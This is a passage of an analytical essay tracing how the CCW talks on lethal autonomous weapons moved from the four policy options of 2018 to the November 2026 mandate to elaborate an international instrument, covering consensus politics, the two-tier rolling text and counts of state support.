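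The confusion comes from treating the decision about what the GGE would do in 2019 as a decision about the four options, which concerned the rules that states should eventually have. A government could oppose negotiations because it wanted a definition first, preferred a declaration, or never wanted new law. Boulanin and colleagues cite "premature" as the five states' argument, but a government's use of that word does not show which of these motives it had. Acheson reports that supporters of the French and German declaration also used it about a treaty. Not every refusal lasted, since the United States organised its own declaration in 2023.

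Still, the campaigners had a reason for grouping the five together. Whatever a government's motive for delay, only existing law applied while the talks continued without a result. A state that calls negotiations premature every year in practice chooses no new measures, at least until it explains what would change its mind. Australia named some conditions, including a shared definition, but under the consensus rule any party, including Australia, could stop the GGE from meeting them.

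### How the August session ended

By the last days of August, delegations were considering three possible mandates for 2019. They could keep the discussion mandate, amend it so that the GGE would compile elements for an outcome document, or adopt the negotiating mandate proposed by Austria, Brazil and Chile. Germany's amendment took the second approach. Unlike the discussion mandate, it would have required the group to choose, because it called for "agreeing options".

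Opponents of changing the mandate replied that it was already flexible enough to allow more intensive work. After about eight hours of overtime, by Surber's count, the group agreed to keep the old mandate without Germany's addition. This decision also needed consensus, so supporters of a treaty could have blocked it, but they would have risked having no talks at all.

The parties did not settle the number of days until their annual meeting of 21–23 November. Some states wanted twenty days to speed up the work, while others pointed to the cost of sending delegations. One delegation had already suggested five days in August. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the parties cut the recommended ten days to seven at Russia's insistence and scheduled five of them for March 2019 and two for August. Russia's leverage probably came from the same rule, because a state that could do without the talks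 had less to lose from a deadlock than states that wanted more of them. Australia had spoken in favour of the full ten days, another reason not to treat the five states as a bloc.

### An artillery round under the four options

How much the options differ in practice can be seen with the anti-tank artillery round, which has a 200-metre search circle and cannot be recalled after release. Its presenter at the GGE was probably Swedish, since Surber mentions a Swedish talk entitled "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?". Annex III does not apply the four options to this round, so each option's requirements for a state that owns it must be inferred from the option's wording.

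Under a treaty, whether the owner could keep the round would depend on the type of rule. A ban on every weapon able to select and attack targets unaided would force the owner to give it up. Regulations might let the owner keep it for use against armoured vehicles in areas where commanders had good reason to expect no civilians. A duty of human control is harder to apply, because the gunner chooses the area but the round selects the tank using its sensors. If control means that a person must pick the individual vehicle, the owner would have to withdraw the round or redesign it so that someone could confirm the target. If choosing the place, time and kind of target is enough, the owner could keep the round as it is. None of these rules would bind an owner that had not consented to the treaty.

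A political declaration would commit the owner to the principle that humans make the final decision on the use of force. The owner could maintain that the gunner makes that decision by firing. Other governments might object that the gunner does not know which vehicle, if any, the round will hit, but the owner would break no law by keeping the weapon.

Clarifying existing law would mostly require the owner to explain the round, which has already passed legal reviews in two states. Other governments could ask how often the sensors mistake a bus or a tractor for a tank, what gunners must know about the target area before firing, and whether the reviewers considered civilians who drive into the area afterward. People control the round during design, testing, training and firing, but they cannot abort the attack. The group's conclusions mention human intervention during a weapon's operation only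 "to the extent possible or feasible", and the owner would presumably reply that intervention is not feasible here.

With no new legal measures, the owner would have no additional duties. Its commanders would still have to apply IHL each time they used the round, and hold fire if they expected excessive harm to civilians. They could point out that nobody can recall an ordinary shell either. The presenter also argued that the round's precision gives it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. But a gunner aims an ordinary shell at a particular spot, while this round can strike anything in the search area that its sensors classify as a tank.

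## How later talks used the four options, 2019 to 2026

Governments never chose among the four options of 2018. They debated them again in 2019, reworded them in 2022, and from 2024 drafted a text that could become either a treaty or a political document. In November 2026, the parties to the CCW agreed to work on an "international instrument" but still left open whether it would be legally binding.

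### Eleven principles and a fifth option

States agreed more easily on principles. The 2018 report had also contained ten "possible guiding principles". They included the principles that IHL applies fully to all weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions on using them, and that states should review new weapons and consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. In 2019 the GGE added an eleventh, that interaction between people and machines at any stage of a weapon's life should ensure compliance with international law. The parties endorsed all eleven that November. Supporters of every option could accept them, because a principle such as human responsibility is compatible with both a new treaty and existing law.

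The options changed little in 2019. The chair's summary, an addendum to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), repeats the original four with some new detail, such as an annual review mechanism within the CCW. The one new proposal was for a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies. This would have merged the second and third options by using a political document to clarify existing law.

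The chair also noted that states would have to decide what type and degree of human control to require or recommend, whatever legal form they chose. They might, for instance, call for direct control with specific exceptions, or for "meaningful" control with specific prohibitions. Delegations could get around the deadlock by discussing this without first choosing between a treaty and a declaration, but the parties did not base a mandate on this approach until the end of 2023.

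In the meantime they asked the group to clarify and develop a "normative and operational framework". Treaties and declarations are both normative, and "operational" can cover training, testing and weapons reviews, so each delegation could read its preferred option into the phrase.

The vague wording helped less when the group had to write a substantive report. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that Russia and a handful of other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft in 2021. The Belgian chair had to turn it into a summary under his own responsibility. Cuba had called for a treaty in 2018, so not all the objections came from states content with existing law. The Review Conference that December had little to build on, and The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked any progress there towards binding rules.

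The conference kept the group going and instructed it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) includes a new version of the list in its conclusions. The group adopted these conclusions by consensus, as it had in 2018, whereas the 2019 wording is the chair's alone.

| Option | 2018 conclusions | 2019 chair's summary | 2022 conclusions |
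|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Prohibitions and regulations, or a duty of human control | Prohibitions, regulations, positive obligations or a mixture, in a protocol or a separate treaty | Legally binding instruments under the CCW |
| Declaration | A political declaration | A political declaration, possibly leading to a code of conduct | A non-legally binding instrument |
| Clarification | Clarity on existing law, with best practices and weapons reviews | Better weapons reviews and shared practice | Clarity on implementing existing obligations |
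| No new measures | No further legal measures | No further legal measures | No further legal measures |
| Addition | None | A compilation like the Montreux Document | Prohibition and regulation "on the basis of IHL" |

By 2022 the second option had widened from a declaration to any non-binding instrument, which made room for something like the Montreux Document. The more important change was the addition of a fifth option, which "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL". Unlike the first two options, it specifies content rather than legal form, so it could mean a treaty or a political text. A government that considered existing law sufficient could accept even the prohibitions, provided they covered only weapons that IHL already forbids. The fifth option was therefore easier to agree on than a ban, but it might add little to the law.

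Both sides had now proposed texts. Eleven states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft Protocol VI. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly submitted principles and good practices. According to Acheson, in 2018 three of those six states had resisted anything beyond a discussion mandate.

### Drafting elements before choosing a form

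In November 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An element is a component such as a definition, a prohibition or a duty to test. This changed the group's method, because it could now draft a prohibition without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

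This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation in Geneva, and the parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. It took the full three years, with thirty days of formal meetings. In the second session of 2024, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" combining states' proposals, which he revised as the talks went on. Agreement on any passage remained provisional, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

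The rolling text follows the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the rest. How much the first tier would add to existing law depends on which weapons it covers. A March 2026 Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, said the talks aimed to ban LAWS that do not comply with existing international law and regulate others. On that description, most of the new obligations would come from the second tier, since armies already may not lawfully use the weapons in the first.

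Judging by the wording, the text draws on all four 2018 options. Its prohibitions and restrictions resemble what treaty supporters had asked for. Its passages on human control come from both the treaty proposals and the French and German declaration, which also stressed accountability. Its measures to reduce risk during development, testing and use continue the work on clarification. It also states that IHL applies, which was the whole basis of the fourth option. States could therefore find their own ideas in the text and still disagree about its purpose.

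The characterization of LAWS was a bigger change, because states had none in 2018. The December 2025 version describes an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That would probably include the anti-tank artillery round, which finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. But under a two-tier text, a weapon is no longer banned just because it fits the description. The owner would have to show that the round belonged in the second tier and that its gunners met the restrictions there. This may be one reason states could agree on a broad description in 2026 after failing to agree on any in 2018.

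### France and Germany join the call for negotiations

In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 states that the drafting had gone far enough. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) repeated the point in November on behalf of 44 states, of which 42 were parties to the CCW and two, Kiribati and Thailand, were observers. The paper calls the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The signatories offered to keep improving the text until the mandate ended, and wanted to settle any remaining issues in negotiations within the CCW.

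France and Germany were both among the 44. In 2017 they had proposed a political declaration as the first step, and in 2018 France had rejected negotiations on new law. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, reports that twelve other NATO members joined the September statement and criticises Britain for not joining.

The paper calls for negotiations on "an instrument" but never uses the words "legally binding", so signing it did not commit a state to the treaty option. France and Germany could sign without ruling out a political text, and Austria and Brazil could sign in the hope of a protocol. The drafting method had made the coalition larger, partly by leaving out the question of whether the instrument would be legally binding, which had divided its members.

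### What the group agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, its chair presented the result to the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The agreed elements cover a characterization of LAWS, the application of IHL, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The group recommended that the conference endorse these elements, still without prejudging the nature of the instrument, and decide by consensus on future work.

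Reaching consensus meant leaving out points that some delegations wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama said the text lacked ethical considerations and guidance on how to apply human control in practice. France listed gaps on legal reviews of modified weapons, limits to how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission, testing, and putting accountability into practice. Delegations had been asking about reviews of self-modifying weapons since 2018 and still had no common answer.

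At the same meeting, some governments' positions had changed little since 2018, although the debate had shifted considerably. Russia told the committee that its position was unchanged and that it considered IHL sufficient and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control mattered but thought each state should choose its form. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions, which is close to the 2018 mandate.

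The US delegation praised the characterization and the passages on human judgement. It did not rule out an instrument, but argued that one would need more detailed legal and technical work than before. It proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings and specialist subgroups. It also wanted states to share their practice voluntarily and to work out further how existing rules apply to LAWS. Apart from the mention of an instrument, most of this falls under the option of clarifying existing law. The case for more work has some force, since France had named several of the same unresolved questions. But a fast-changing technology will always raise new questions, and a state that wants them answered first can postpone negotiations indefinitely. Austria had already told the meeting that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the issues left over from the group's final week.

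Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the elements and kept the consensus behind them, but did not mention negotiations or a treaty. France said the mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and added that it would work with others on wording everyone could accept. Switzerland aimed for a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. This applied the group's 2018 observation that its options were not mutually exclusive. States could, for example, put the prohibitions in a protocol and the good practices in a declaration.

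### Two proposals for a protocol

In October, treaty supporters Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed their own mandate, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). It would have required negotiators to deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, proposed a slower version. His draft gave negotiators fifteen days a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due in the second year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Schialer was looking for a text that the conference could adopt, so the draft was more a chair's attempt at compromise than a Peruvian demand. However, Peru had joined the 44 states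 that called the rolling text ready for negotiation.

Both drafts would have settled the legal form, because agreeing to draft a protocol meant choosing the first of the 2018 options.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which The News International carried. The article names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of legally binding rules, and says Russia weakened the outcome.

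The 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years, in the words of the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. He told AFP that "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" after some countries objected to that word (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Thöni said the process should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, which is again the two-tier approach.

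The outcome keeps the two years in Schialer's draft but drops the negotiations and the protocol. Losing the protocol probably matters more, because "elaborate" can describe treaty-making at the UN. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. That mandate, however, specified a convention. In 2021 the CCW parties gave their group a mandate to elaborate "possible measures", and no negotiations followed. The new mandate is firmer than the 2021 one because its object is a single instrument, but weaker than the cybercrime mandate because opponents can still argue that the instrument should be a declaration.

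### What the counts of support measure

At the midpoint of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The group had counted 32 states in favour of new law in May 2018, so open support had tripled. This count is the most direct measure of the first option's popularity, but it does not show how soon each state wanted a treaty or which weapons it wanted to ban.

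In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are more than half of the CCW's 128 parties, which on paper is enough for an Article 8 conference without consensus. Panama had suggested looking at that route, citing a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that raised it. But a state that supports negotiations in a forum that includes Russia and the United States may still hesitate to begin them over those two countries' objections. South Africa, which wanted a clear negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, arguing that treaty-making works best when it brings all states together.

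The largest count comes from the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes by majority. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for its resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026, up from 156 for a similar text in 2025. The First Committee includes states outside the CCW, and its resolutions stop short of calling for a treaty. In the 2025 text, it called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots 2025). A government could vote for that and still prefer a declaration, so the 65 states between 98 and 163 can't be counted as supporters of a ban. The vote does show that few governments wanted the CCW to drop the subject.

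### Progress or failure

In a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry described the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and called it "a significant step forward". Switzerland had chaired the conference and had an interest in its success, but a comparison with 2018 partly supports the ministry's view. In 2018 the parties agreed only to keep talking, with no definition and no draft. They now have a characterization, a set of agreed elements and two years to produce an instrument. Russia, which saw no need for new rules, did not block any of this.

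Critics compared the outcome with what nearly a hundred states had asked for. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not clearly committed to negotiating binding rules straight away. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director pointed out that armed forces are already using AI to select targets while the talks continue. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

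Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the result with, but part of it can be tested. The Swiss description will have been accurate if delegations spend 2027 drafting obligations and deciding whom they would bind. If delegations return to debating whether IHL needs any additions, the mandate will have been another discussion mandate with a stronger title. The critics have the better evidence so far, since the parties have rewritten the group's instructions several times since 2018 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

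### The 2018 list or the consensus rule

The later talks can be read as developing the 2018 list. Later chairs kept its categories, the 2022 conclusions repeat most of them, and the rolling text combines material from all four. The 2018 report's remark that the options were not mutually exclusive gave delegations a reason to combine them.

But the list mostly recorded positions that governments already held. France, Germany and the Non-Aligned Movement had all made their proposals before the group drew up the list. Even the wording that kept the legal form open came earlier, since the agenda item under which delegations discussed options in 2018 already included the phrase "without prejudging policy outcomes". With or without a list, any mandate needed the agreement of states that wanted a treaty and states that rejected one, so a phrase that postponed the choice was the obvious compromise.

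The consensus rule also seems to explain why growing support for a treaty did not settle the legal form. The number of states openly in favour of a treaty tripled in eight years, but the legal form remained as undecided as before. If the list of options had guided the talks, such a large shift in support between them should have affected the outcome. Under consensus it did not have to, because Russia's objection carried as much weight in 2026 as it had in 2018.

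The consensus rule does not explain everything. The First Committee decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, yet its 2025 resolution referred only to "future negotiation", perhaps because its sponsors wanted as many votes as possible. The consensus rule alone would not have produced the two-tier approach either. Governments that wanted prohibitions and governments that wanted to keep most of their weapons spent years drafting it, and the list of four options probably helped by giving both groups a shared set of proposals to draw on.
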